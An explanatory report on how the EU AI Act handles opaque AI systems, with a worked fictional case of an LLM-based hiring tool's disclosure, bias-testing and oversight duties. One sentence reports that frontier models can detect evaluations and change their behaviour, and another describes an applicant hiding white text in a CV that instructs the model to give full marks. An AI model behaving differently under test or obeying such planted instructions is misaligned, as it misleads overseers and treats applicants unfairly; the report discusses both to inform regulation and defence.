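# The EU AI Act and opaque AI systems: duties of transparency, accountability and trustworthiness

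## What the Act regulates and why AI systems are opaque

The EU AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) is a European Union law on the making, sale and use of artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. The law firm Cooley points out that the Act covers companies anywhere in the world if they place AI systems on the EU market or if people in the Union use the output. In July 2026 lawmakers amended the Act for the first time, through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendments moved several deadlines and added a ban, but left the Act's structure in place.

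The Act defines an AI system as one that "infers" from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. A payroll program that applies a formula someone typed in does not infer in this sense, so it falls outside the definition, but a program that derives its formula from past examples is covered. Some systems with no learned formula also count. The 2026 amendments list expert systems, which apply logical rules to a store of human knowledge, among the AI technologies that certifying bodies may assess. The Act therefore covers some systems that a specialist can read line by line and others that nobody can read that way.

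*AI Act*, the European Commission's public page on the law, explains that the Act is needed because people often cannot find out why an AI system made a decision, so they cannot easily tell whether it treated a job applicant or benefit claimant unfairly. This problem is usually called opacity, which means a given person's inability to find out how a system processes data or why it gave an output. A system may therefore be opaque to the applicant but fairly clear to the engineer.

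### How a trained model turns data into an output

Take software that ranks job applications with a neural network, the kind of model behind most recent AI. The software first turns each application into numbers. Years of experience are a number already; words become long lists of numbers. These pass through layers of small calculating units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each number that reaches it by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant *b* (the bias), and puts the sum through an activation function σ, which works roughly like a threshold:

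$$\text{output} = \sigma(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

Suppose a neuron receives the numbers 3 and 1, its weights are 0.5 and −0.8, and its bias is 0.1. The sum is 1.5 − 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.8. One common activation function leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, so this neuron sends 0.8 to the next layer. The last layer produces the applicant's score. Anyone with the weights could redo the whole calculation by hand, though this would be impractical for a large model. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026), a study of the global politics of AI, puts current language models at hundreds of billions or trillions of parameters, meaning weights and biases.

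No person chooses those weights. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, lay out the procedure that produces them. Developers decide how many neurons the network has and how they connect, then give the weights initial values, usually random ones. They feed in examples with known answers, say past applications with the label "hired" or "rejected". A loss function measures how far each output $f_w(x)$ lies from the true label $y$; a common choice is the squared difference, $(y - f_w(x))^2$. A method called gradient descent then works out, for every weight, which small change would reduce the loss, and makes that change:

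$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

Here $L$ is the average loss over the examples, and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. After many repetitions, the developers test the network on examples they kept out of training. They put it into use if it does well, and otherwise adjust the settings and train it again.

So the developers' main evidence that the network works is its score on the test examples. They never needed to know what rule it follows. If past recruiters preferred men, the labels contain that preference, and the network reduces its loss by reproducing it.

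### Secrecy, lack of expertise, complexity

In 2016 the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity, and later writers have mostly kept her division. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) restates them as deliberate secrecy by companies or states, most readers' technical illiteracy, and a mismatch between mathematical optimisation in very many dimensions and human reasoning. The division is useful because each source calls for a different remedy.

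Secrecy is the easiest source of opacity to remove, at least in principle. Some US courts use COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, describes it as a statistical model that any reviewer with statistical training could assess if the owner granted access, but the owner treats the method as a trade secret. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court could not verify the method. It allowed the tool's use but required written warnings about its limits. A law that forced the owner to disclose the method would solve most of this problem. *The Tyranny of Data?* (2016) suggests legislation that pushes decision-makers towards open-source systems, but notes that companies and governments have strong interests against it.

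Disclosure does not help people who lack the expertise to understand what is disclosed. A claimant who cannot read code is no better off for receiving the source code of a benefits system. *The Tyranny of Data?* proposes more teaching of computational thinking, and independent experts who advise the people affected. The second idea seems more realistic, since few people will learn statistics to contest one letter from a welfare office.

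Opacity is hardest to remove when it comes from complexity. An expert who has every weight of a large network, all its training data and a full record of the training run may still be unable to state why it ranked one applicant below another. Developers have this access, yet they are still puzzled. As evidence, the philosophers Stein and Raidl cite the great effort researchers put into explaining what happens during training, long after they could observe all of it. They trace the difficulty to three properties that training shares with complex systems in nature.

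The outcome of training depends on the starting weights, and even a tiny difference in them can change it. Each adjustment starts from the weights that earlier adjustments produced, and different examples would have led to different weights. Removing these properties of training would change how the networks learn, so Stein and Raidl conclude that some opacity in machine learning may be irreducible.

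That "may" is worth keeping, since their argument about the training process is conceptual, and they expect only that a better grasp of training would "most likely" also help with understanding individual predictions. The argument establishes that access is not enough, but not that understanding is impossible. *Brokerage in the Black Box* less carefully describes the predictions of modern systems as non-reproducible. This is usually wrong for a ranking network with fixed weights, which will give the same application the same score tomorrow. Language models do vary from one answer to the next, mostly because their operators have them pick words partly at random.

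Developers have two standard responses to complexity. They can use a simpler model that people can read, though it may be less accurate. Or they can keep the complex model and apply an explanation method, a technique that estimates which inputs produced an output, though the estimate can be wrong. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* presents explanations as a promising remedy for both complexity and lack of expertise, but *Brokerage in the Black Box* argues that they cannot reliably identify causes.

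Lawyers further object that people overstate technical opacity, and that it distracts from deliberate opacity (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026, *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*). Decision-makers usually defend secrecy on the grounds that competitors would copy the system or that applicants would game it to get good results they do not deserve. These dangers can be real, but they also give an organisation whose system works badly a convenient reason to keep it secret.

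Cofone and Strandburg point out that a company can disclose a lot about a model even if it is inscrutable, such as the characteristics of its training data, the main design choices, and how often it errs and for which groups. Error rates reveal almost nothing useful to competitors or people trying to game the system, so they can serve as an easy first check. If a system wrongly rejects one group far more often than another, the decision-maker would have to explain the pattern or disclose more. Amazon, for example, discovered by testing an experimental CV-screening program that it put women at a disadvantage, without having to interpret the model's weights.

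This reply is right about systems as a whole but not about individual decisions. Error rates can show that a hiring tool treats women badly on average, but they do not explain why it rejected a particular woman. Disclosure can therefore help an authority or a company deciding whether to buy a lot, but it helps a person contesting one decision much less.

Even error rates and test results are reliable only if a system behaves the same way in testing as in use. Rost notes that recent frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, can often detect an evaluation and adjust their behaviour, and that full access to weights and training logs does not solve this. He argues that the nature of opacity changes as systems become more capable than their overseers. He offers the broader pattern as a hypothesis, based on one analyst's ratings of six regulatory arrangements.

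### From the 2019 guidelines to binding articles

The idea of "trustworthy AI" is older than the Act. In 2019 a High-Level Expert Group appointed by the Commission published ethics guidelines with seven requirements. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) lists them: human agency and oversight; technical robustness and safety; privacy and data governance; transparency; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; societal and environmental well-being; and accountability. The group wanted data, systems and even business models to be transparent, and decisions to be explained "in a manner adapted to the stakeholder concerned". Under accountability, it asked for systems that outsiders can audit and for accessible redress.

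The seven principles were not binding, and Recital 27 of the Act repeats them as non-binding while encouraging companies, researchers and standards bodies to take them into account. Recitals are the numbered explanations at the front of an EU law. They can guide a court in reading an article, but they create no duties of their own.

The Act sets out its duties in its articles, which cover some of the seven requirements more fully than others. For high-risk systems, Article 10 covers data governance, Article 13 transparency, Article 14 human oversight and Article 15 robustness. A separate Article 50 covers transparency for chatbots and generated media. The accountability duties for high-risk systems are risk management (Article 9), technical documentation (Article 11), automatic logs (Article 12) and a quality management system (Article 17). Fairness has no article of its own and appears mainly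 in Article 10, as a duty to look for bias in data and correct it. Environmental well-being appears mainly in the voluntary codes of conduct under Article 95.

The call for explanations also narrowed. Verma and colleagues observe that the Act treats explainability as essential to trust but contains no specific rules or techniques for achieving it. *Recital 72* of the EU AI Act presents transparency as a response to "concerns related to opacity and complexity of certain AI systems". Its remedy is to give the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, instructions on the system's capabilities and limits. The recital also calls for designs that let deployers understand how a system works, but it does not specify how much understanding a provider can offer when the system is a large neural network. Most of what it calls for is information about performance, which a provider can supply without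 being able to explain any single output.

### Risk categories and roles

The Act sorts AI by what people use it for, and the Commission describes four levels of risk. The highest level covers nine banned practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition at work and in schools, and, since December 2026, systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent. The second level covers high-risk systems, and the third covers limited-risk systems such as chatbots, where the main duty is to tell people that AI is involved. The great majority of systems, such as spam filters, are in the lowest level and pose little or no risk. The levels can overlap, so a chatbot that interviews job applicants may have to meet both the high-risk and limited-risk duties.

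An AI system counts as high-risk in two cases. The first is when it serves a purpose listed in Annex III, which covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The second is when it is a safety part of a product, such as a medical device, that already needs an outside safety check under the EU laws in Annex I. The 2026 amendments removed machinery from the second case and left it to the EU's machinery law, which is to receive equivalent rules.

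Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt a system listed in Annex III from the high-risk category if the provider itself concludes that the system poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider must document this assessment, show it to authorities on request and register the system in an EU database. The Commission wanted to drop the registration step in 2026, but Parliament and the Council kept it in a lighter form. Without registration, outsiders would have had little chance of noticing that a provider had used the exemption.

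Rost objects that the Act puts the same technology in different risk categories depending on context, and that it does not explain this in terms accessible to the people affected. Face recognition, for example, is high-risk in police work and minimal-risk in a photo app. The complaint about explanation has some merit, but varying the category by context is easy to defend, because a wrong match does far more harm to a suspect than to someone sorting holiday pictures.

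The Act regulates general-purpose models, such as large language models, separately because their makers cannot know every use in advance. All providers of these models must document them. Providers whose models carry "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risk from the most capable models, have further duties.

A company's duties under the Act depend on its role. The provider develops a system or model, or has someone develop it, and markets it under its own name. The deployer uses a system under its own authority for anything other than private purposes. If a software firm sells a CV-ranking tool to a supermarket chain, the firm is the provider, the chain is the deployer, and the job applicant is the affected person. If the tool runs on another company's language model, that company is the provider of the general-purpose model.

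Under Article 25, a company becomes the provider of someone else's AI system if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or repurposes an ordinary system for a high-risk use. The 2026 amendments specify that the original provider must then hand over sufficient technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. The original provider is exempt if it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. Cautious providers will presumably add this condition to every contract, and a company that ignores it will have to document a system it did not build.

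### Who must be told what

| Recipient | Information | Who supplies it | Articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer of a high-risk system | Instructions for use | Provider | 13 |
| Market surveillance authority (the national body that checks AI systems) | Technical documentation, and logs on request | Provider | 11, 12, 21 |
| AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models) | Technical documentation of the model, on request | Model provider | 53 |
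| Company building on a general-purpose model | The model's capabilities and limits | Model provider | 53 |
| Affected person | Notice that a high-risk system plays a part in a decision about them; in some cases an explanation on request | Deployer | 26, 86 |
| Public | Summary of a model's training data; entries in the EU database; notices and labels for chatbots and generated media | Providers, and deployers for some entries and labels | 49, 50, 53, 71 |

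Authorities receive the most detailed documentation, while the person whose application failed receives the least information. This is partly justified. Cofone and Strandburg favour such graded disclosure because different audiences use the same information differently and anything public also reaches competitors. But it makes the affected person depend on an authority having the file, the staff to read it and the will to act. Rost adds that civil society groups lack the documents needed to audit high-risk systems independently.

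Article 77 gives equality bodies and other public authorities that protect fundamental rights access to documentation they need for their work. Since the 2026 amendments, they must request it from the market surveillance authority, which must, where necessary, obtain it from the provider or deployer without undue delay. These bodies keep any power that other laws give them to question companies directly.

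### The timetable and the postponement

The first eight bans have applied since 2 February 2025. The other duties arrive as follows:

- 2 August 2025: the duties of providers of general-purpose models began.
- 2 August 2026: the duties to disclose AI use under Article 50 began, and the AI Office gained its enforcement powers.
- 2 December 2026: providers of generative systems that were on the market before 2 August 2026 had to mark their output in machine-readable form. Newer systems had no such grace period, as the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) notes. The ninth ban began on the same day.
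- 2 December 2027: the duties for high-risk systems under Annex III begin.
- 2 August 2028: the duties for high-risk systems under Annex I begin.
- 2 August 2030: older high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply.

The 2030 deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities is in Article 111(2), which deals with systems already on the market when the high-risk duties begin. A welfare office that starts using a newly launched system in 2029 therefore cannot rely on it, although Cooley lists 2030 as the new deadline for public-authority systems in general.

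For private users the same article is more lenient. A high-risk system that reached the market before the relevant date is exempt from the Act's high-risk rules until its design changes significantly. If one unit was sold before that date, every later unit of the same type and model is exempt on the same terms. A CV-ranking tool launched in November 2027 could therefore stay on sale for years without the documentation that a rival launched in January 2028 must have. Providers update such software often, so how many keep the exemption will depend on what regulators treat as a significant change.

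The high-risk rules were originally due on 2 August 2026 for Annex III and a year later for products. In recitals 2 and 40 of the amendments, the European Union's legislators explained that they delayed the rules because the technical standards that set out how to comply, the national authorities and the bodies that certify systems were all late. They concluded that keeping the original dates would have raised costs without justification. According to Rost, 14 of the 27 member states had designated no national authority by the deadline. Cooley also records pressure from industry and member states to delay the rules.

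In November 2025 the Commission proposed that the duties start six or twelve months after it had confirmed that standards and other support were available. The law firm Cuatrecasas reports in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) that Parliament and the Council both rejected this and insisted on fixed dates. Companies can plan around a fixed date, and nobody can extend the delay by being slow with the standards. But the Annex III duties will begin on 2 December 2027 even if the standards are late again.

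## A hiring tool built on a language model: what its maker must disclose and record

Tamsel is a fictional software company with thirty employees. It sells a tool that ranks job applications, and its first big customer is a supermarket chain. The tool sends each CV, the job description and written instructions to a large language model trained by another firm, and the model returns a score from 0 to 100. The chain's recruiters see every applicant who scores 70 or more, highest first, and decide whom to interview.

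Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, studied a system of this kind with developers and compliance staff at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo. They split the process into five stages. The software extracts jobs, dates and skills from the CV, turns the text into a vector (a long list of numbers), compares it with the vector of the job description, and ranks the applicants. A person then makes the final decision. A common way to compare two vectors is the cosine of the angle between them:

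$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a_1b_1 + a_2b_2 + \dots + a_nb_n}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

For a CV with the vector (3, 1) and a job with the vector (2, 2), this gives 8 / (3.16 × 2.83) ≈ 0.89, where 1 means the vectors point the same way. Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, and a single number seldom represents anything as simple as years of experience. The result shows how similar the CV and the job are, but not in what respect. Older tools counted keywords, which a recruiter could at least find in the CV. In Tamsel's design, a single request to the language model covers extraction, comparison and scoring. Punzi and colleagues point out that this makes it considerably harder to demonstrate compliance with the Act.

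### Why the tool is high-risk

Annex III, point 4(a), covers AI systems intended for recruiting or selecting people, including systems that filter applications or evaluate candidates. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) classify a ranking tool much like Tamsel's as high-risk. The Commission released the draft on 19 May 2026 for consultation until 23 July, according to its *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* page. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the Act means.

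In the draft, the European Commission rejects the argument that a tool like Tamsel's falls outside the category because a recruiter makes every choice. The category depends on the tool's intended purpose, which a human reviewer does not change. It is enough that the scores appreciably influence who gets an interview.

A system can be exempt from the high-risk category under Article 6(3) if it meets any one of four conditions: it performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of completed human work, detects patterns in past decisions without replacing the human assessment, or does preparatory work for an assessment. The European Commission wants all four conditions read narrowly. Its *Employment*, a page of worked examples, accepts software that schedules interviews, checks an applicant's bar membership against the official register, or organises CVs in a database that recruiters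 can search. But it classifies a tool as high-risk if the tool searches CV databases by a recruiter's criteria and produces a shortlist.

Those last two examples differ only slightly. A database that returns search results in order of fit is ranking applicants, and the draft guidelines exclude ranking from narrow procedural tasks. The order matters because a recruiter with two thousand results will probably read only the first few pages.

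Tamsel's tool is high-risk because it profiles applicants. A system listed in Annex III that profiles people is always high-risk, whichever of the four conditions it meets. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone's personal aspects, such as performance at work, and scoring how well an applicant suits a job fits that definition. Selling the CV reader and the scorer as separate products would not change this, because the Commission would assess the modules together if their joint output materially influences a decision about a person. The same applies to AI agents that pass work to one another.

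### How a company becomes the provider

Tamsel is the provider of the tool, and the supermarket chain is the deployer. These roles change if the chain drops Tamsel and someone in its personnel department pastes CVs into a general chatbot and asks for the best twenty. If the chatbot's maker has clearly excluded such uses, the chain becomes the provider under Article 25(1), because it has given a high-risk purpose to a system that was not high-risk. If the maker has not excluded them consistently, the European Commission would treat the chatbot as high-risk, particularly where such uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. An exclusion in the terms of service is not enough if the maker's advertising promotes the chatbot for hiring.

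Taken literally, this would classify many general assistants as high-risk, which gives their makers another reason to exclude recruitment as a use in every document they publish. The Commission was preparing separate guidelines on Article 25 when it published the draft.

### How many duties there are

Two groups of researchers have counted what Articles 9 to 15 require. Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues (2026), in *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources*, who work at Siemens and the Technical University of Munich, split the legal text into single statements and got 111. They removed permissions, introductory phrases and duties of other bodies, which left 87 requirements. Four raters then sorted these by type:

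| Type of requirement | Number | Where most of them are |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses a risk specific to AI, such as biased data or too much trust in the output | 27 | Articles 10, 14 and 15 |
| Prescribes a process | 40 | Article 9, where all 18 are of this type |
| Prescribes a document or its contents | 20 | Article 13, where 14 of the 16 are of this type |

Schnitzer and colleagues conclude that the Act relies mainly on organisation and documentation rather than direct technical controls. Article 9, for instance, requires a provider to run a risk management system but leaves the provider to work out which risks its product carries.

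The raters all had a background in AI engineering or research and worked at the same institution. They agreed least on which requirements address AI risks (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.61, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is full agreement). The count also predates the 2026 amendments. A bigger problem is that it gives every requirement the same weight, even though stating the provider's contact details takes a minute and showing that a system is appropriately accurate may take months.

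Punzi and colleagues turned the same seven articles and Annex IV into a checklist for hiring systems, with 94 items and 488 questions. At an hour per question, one Tamsel employee would need about twelve weeks to answer them. Punzi and colleagues have not yet evaluated the checklist with users, and no job applicants helped write it.

### Data: Article 10 and the test for bias

Article 10 requires training, validation and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The provider must keep track of where the data came from, how it prepared the data, and what it assumed the data measure. It must also look for bias and take appropriate measures against it.

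Because Tamsel did not train a model, Article 10(6) applies these rules only to its test data. The checklist by Punzi and colleagues takes the same approach. It includes questions on which languages the tool supports, who labelled the test CVs, and whether those CVs resemble the ones the tool will process in real use. If Tamsel tests the tool on office workers' CVs in English, the results will show little about how it performs on warehouse workers' CVs in Polish.

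This reading keeps the duty manageable, but it leaves out the data the language model learned from, which is probably the source of any prejudice the model has. A stricter lawyer could argue that the rules should cover that data too, because Tamsel's system uses a trained model, and this would give Tamsel a duty it cannot perform.

Suppose Tamsel tests the tool on 1,000 past applications to the chain, 600 from men and 400 from women. Two experienced recruiters read all of them without seeing the scores and agree on whom they would shortlist. The results, all invented, are as follows:

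| | Men | Women | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| On the recruiters' shortlist | 150 (25%) | 100 (25%) | 250 |
| On the tool's shortlist | 180 (30%) | 84 (21%) | 264 |
| On the recruiters' shortlist but not the tool's | 38 | 45 | 83 |

The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.21 / 0.30 = 0.70. At the men's rate, 120 women would have made the tool's list, 36 more than did. If the underlying rates were equal, chance would produce a gap this large about once in 600 tests.

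The recruiters picked the same share of women and men, which suggests that weaker applications from women don't explain the gap. Of the applicants the recruiters wanted, the tool left out 45 of the 100 women (45%) and 38 of the 150 men (25%). This comparison is fair only if the recruiters' choices were fair.

The Act sets no threshold for these figures. US agencies adopted a rule of thumb in 1978 that treats a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact, and Tamsel's tool would fall below it. EU equality law has no fixed ratio, but a practice that puts one sex at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless the employer can justify it. Tamsel must take appropriate measures to address the gap it found, but has to decide for itself what size of gap is acceptable.

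EU data protection law generally bars organisations from processing "special categories" of data, which include ethnic origin, health, religion and sexual orientation, but not sex. A test for bias against ethnic minorities or disabled applicants therefore needs an exception. The 2026 amendments put this exception in a new article, ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 4a AI Act Processing of special categories of personal data*. A provider may use such data only where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, with safeguards, and only if other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough.

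That last condition may be hard to meet. Tamsel could write made-up CVs in pairs, identical except for a German or a Turkish name, and compare the scores. This test needs nobody's sensitive data, so an authority might say that Tamsel may not use real sensitive data. But paired CVs show only the effect of the detail that Tamsel changed, not whether the tool gives lower scores for schools or career paths that are common in one group. To find that out, Tamsel needs data on real applicants whose ethnic origin it knows, which is probably the best argument for relying on Article 4a.

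### Technical documentation and logs

Before it sells the tool, Tamsel must compile the technical documentation that Article 11 and Annex IV require, then keep it up to date and available to authorities for ten years. The file must describe the system's general logic, the main design choices and the reasons for them, what the system is meant to optimise, and how Tamsel tested it, with dated and signed test reports. It must also cover pre-trained systems from other companies and how Tamsel integrated them. A company of Tamsel's size may use a simplified form.

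The most important design choice in this tool is probably the wording of the model's instructions. "Rate this applicant's suitability" leaves nearly everything to the model, while a list of six requirements with points for each leaves much less. Punzi and colleagues suggest filing these instructions with ablation tests, in which the developer removes one part of a CV and records how the score changes. If scores fall by ten points on average when the hobbies are missing, hobbies affect the score more than they should. Tamsel can run such tests without access to the model's weights.

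Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how it works. It sets minimum contents only for the logs of remote biometric identification systems, such as face recognition in public places, so Tamsel must decide what a useful log of a hiring decision contains. A date and a score would not be much use to an investigator. To repeat the calculation, she would also need the CV as the model received it, the version of the model, the written instructions and the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words, and she might still get a different score.

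The provider and the deployer must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months. The logs contain personal data, so data protection law discourages keeping them much longer than necessary. An applicant who first suspects discrimination in the eighth month may therefore find that the logs have been deleted.

### Accuracy

Article 15 requires a high-risk system to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but the Act gives no figures. Technical standards are meant to supply the detail. The European Parliament's research service reports that only one of them, on quality management, had been published by October 2026. The provider must state the system's accuracy, and how it was measured, in the instructions for use.

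The choice of measure affects how good the tool looks. In the test above, the tool and the recruiters agreed on 820 of the 1,000 applications, so Tamsel could truthfully advertise 82% accuracy. But a program that rejected everybody would score 75%, because it would agree with the recruiters on the 750 applicants they didn't want. The share of wanted applicants the tool missed is more informative. It left out 83 of the 250 people the recruiters wanted, or about one in three.

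Robustness includes coping with changes in the language model. Punzi and colleagues say a provider should use version control and a fallback to prepare for events such as updates, outages and shifts in behaviour at the supplier. Cybersecurity includes protection against inputs designed to fool the system. For example, an applicant could hide a line of white text in a CV that instructs the model to award full marks, and Tamsel has to filter out such tricks.

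### Instructions for use, item by item

Article 13(3) lists the information the supermarket chain must receive. In the table below, the middle column follows the current text on the European Commission's *Article 13* page, and the right-hand column shows what Tamsel might write.

| Item | Required content | Tamsel's answer |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Name and contact details of the provider | Address and support line |
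| (b)(i) | Intended purpose | Ranking applications for shop and warehouse jobs, but not promotion or dismissal |
| (b)(ii) | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and circumstances that may affect them | Test results, with a warning that the supplier may change the model |
| (b)(iii) | Circumstances that may lead to risks to health, safety or fundamental rights | CVs in languages outside the test; recruiters who treat a score below 70 as a rejection |
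| (b)(iv) | Where applicable, technical means of explaining the output | Display of the CV passages that match each requirement |
| (b)(v) | When appropriate, performance for specific groups | Results for men and women; none for ethnic origin or disability |
| (b)(vi) | When appropriate, specifications for input data, or relevant information on training, validation and test data | Readable files in English or German; a description of the test data; little on the model's training data |
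| (b)(vii) | Where applicable, information for interpreting the output | The score is not a probability of success in the job, and Tamsel chose the cut-off of 70 |
| (c) | Changes to the system that the provider planned in advance, if any | Yearly revision of the written instructions to the model |
| (d) | Measures for human oversight | Override button; monthly reading of a sample of low-scoring CVs |
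| (e) | Hardware, expected lifetime, maintenance and updates | A web browser; the lifetime depends on when the supplier withdraws the model |
| (f) | Where relevant, how to collect, store and interpret logs | Export function with a guide |

Half of the twelve items come with a condition such as "where applicable". They include the ones that would help a recruiter most to question a score. An honest entry for items (b)(ii) and (b)(v) might read:

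> In March 2027 we tested version 2.3 on 1,000 past applications for shop and warehouse jobs. Two recruiters read every application without seeing the tool's score. They shortlisted 250 applicants, 150 men and 100 women. The tool left out 83 of these applicants, 38 of the men and 45 of the women. Across all 1,000 applications, the tool shortlisted 30% of men and 21% of women, a ratio of 0.70. We do not know what causes this gap. Until we have reduced it, a recruiter should read all applications that score between 50 and 69. We have not tested for differences by ethnic origin or disability. These results apply only to the model version named on page 2.

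Publishing these figures may make Tamsel look worse than a rival that publishes nothing. But Tamsel would find it hard to defend leaving them out as not "appropriate", since the Commission gives the low ranking of women and disabled people as a reason why hiring tools are high-risk. Annex IV also requires the technical documentation to state the accuracy for specific groups, with only a general proviso that its items apply "as applicable". An authority could therefore find the figures in that documentation even if Tamsel kept them from its customers.

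### Design for human oversight

Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, so instructions alone are not enough. The person overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of the tendency to trust it too much, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Tamsel could hide the score until the recruiter has opened the CV, or mix a few low-scoring applications into the list without marking them.

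Checking that such features exist is much easier than checking that they work. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) sorts the duties for high-risk systems under eleven headings and matches each with ways of verifying it. It distinguishes controls, which establish that a procedure or safeguard is in place, from tests, which measure how the system behaves. Five of the seven checks for technical robustness are tests, but all seven for human oversight are controls, such as confirming that an operator can take over at any time. A hiring tool could pass all seven even if the recruiters using it never overruled it. Experiments are needed to find out whether human reviewers catch errors.

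### What the company cannot find out about the model

Tamsel knows that its tool shortlists too few women, but not why. It cannot see the text the language model was trained on, so it cannot check whether that text included, for example, decades of hiring advice critical of career breaks. It also does not know how the supplier adjusted the model after the initial training, or whether the next update will narrow or widen the gap.

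The language model's supplier must give Tamsel some documentation, but Punzi and colleagues point out that this is only part of what the supplier must have ready for the AI Office. Trade secrets further limit what Tamsel receives. Yet Tamsel is legally responsible for the finished hiring tool.

Article 25(4) could narrow the gap by requiring the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. It is doubtful that a company of thirty people can get much from one of the world's largest AI developers this way. The AI Office may publish voluntary model terms for such contracts, but had not done so when Punzi and colleagues wrote. The 2026 amendments added a more specific right to documentation and testing access, but it seems not to help Tamsel, because it covers companies that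 take over or repurpose an existing AI system and Tamsel built a new one from a model.

Tamsel could switch to an open-weight model, which it can download and run itself. The model would then change only when Tamsel chose, and its engineers could apply explanation methods to the model's internal calculations. But having the weights would not reveal the training data or make the network readable. Punzi and colleagues attribute companies' preference for closed models to market pressure and better performance.

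Tamsel can still run experiments on a closed model. It could remove first names and other signs of sex from the CVs and run them all again. If the men's result stays at 180 while the women's rises from 84 to 104, those signs probably account for about 20 of the 36 missing women. Next, Tamsel could tell the model to disregard gaps in employment and see whether the rest of the difference shrinks. It may well get the ratio close to 1 without learning what in the training data caused the problem. The Act requires appropriate measures against bias but does not require Tamsel to explain where the bias came from.

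But a repair like this holds only for what Tamsel tested. The new instructions may help women but hurt older applicants, and an update by the supplier may undo their effect. Tamsel would have to keep using the same model version for as long as the supplier allows, and repeat the whole test after every change.

### Must the model itself be interpretable?

Article 13(1) requires high-risk systems to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". This duty starts only in December 2027, so no court has yet had to apply it. The sentence allows a demanding and a lenient reading, and Tamsel's business may depend on which reading prevails.

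On the demanding reading, the recruiter must be able to learn why an applicant received a score, so the model must be interpretable or at least come with a reliable explanation method. The article's structure supports this reading, since paragraph 1 covers how a provider designs and develops the system, while paragraphs 2 and 3 cover the instructions. If good instructions were enough, paragraph 1 would be superfluous. Article 14, on human oversight, also supports it. Punzi and colleagues derive several questions from that article, including which interpretability tools the provider supplies, reasoning that recruiters should understand a score before deciding whether to override it.

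The lenient reading takes "interpret" in its everyday sense. A recruiter can interpret a score if she knows what it measures, how often it is wrong and when to ignore it, just as people use a thermometer without knowing how it works. Several details of the text favour this reading. The transparency has to be only "sufficient", and the next sentence of Article 13(1) ties its type and degree to the provider's and deployer's duties. Item (b)(iv) in the list of what the instructions must contain gives stronger support, because it requires a description of the system's means of explaining its output only "where applicable". Those words make little sense unless some lawful high-risk systems have no such means.

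Schnitzer and colleagues class 14 of the 16 requirements in Article 13 as documentation, which seems to support the lenient side. However, their list of AI risks includes output that "lacks interpretability", which they trace to Article 13(1), so their count does not settle the dispute.

The lenient reading fits the wording better. If the legislators had wanted to keep neural networks out of hiring, they would surely have said so. But paragraph 1 must still add something to the instructions, and that is most naturally a requirement about the design of the output. A bare score of 64 gives a recruiter nothing to check. Tamsel could instead show each job requirement next to the passage in the CV that meets it, and mark the requirements for which the model found no passage. The recruiter could then see, for example, that the model missed a forklift licence on page 2. She can do this without knowing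 how the network works, because a CV is short enough for her to read herself.

Asking the model to write out its reasons is a weaker solution, because its explanation may not match what produced the score. Even the best display helps only applicants whose files a recruiter opens. In Tamsel's test, 736 of the 1,000 applicants scored below the cut-off, and recruiters who work through the shortlist from the top would never see them.

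### What the employer must tell workers and applicants

Under Article 26, the supermarket chain must follow Tamsel's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and monitor the tool in use. If the chain finds that the tool may pose a risk, it must stop using the tool and inform Tamsel and the market surveillance authority. Where the chain controls the input data, it must ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the tool's purpose.

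An employer must also inform its workers and their representatives before it uses a high-risk system on them at the workplace. This duty applies if the chain ranks its own cashiers for shift manager jobs. Article 26(11) covers outside applicants, requiring deployers to tell people that a high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them. Recital 93, which is not binding, adds that the notice should include the system's purpose, the type of decision and the right to an explanation.

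Under the article alone, the line "We use an AI system to help us select applicants" at the bottom of a web form might be enough. The chain does not have to pass on Tamsel's instructions for use. A woman who scored 64 would learn that software was involved, but she would not learn her score, the cut-off, or that the tool had left out 45 of 100 suitable women in its last test.

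## Who checks the maker of a high-risk system and who pays for harm

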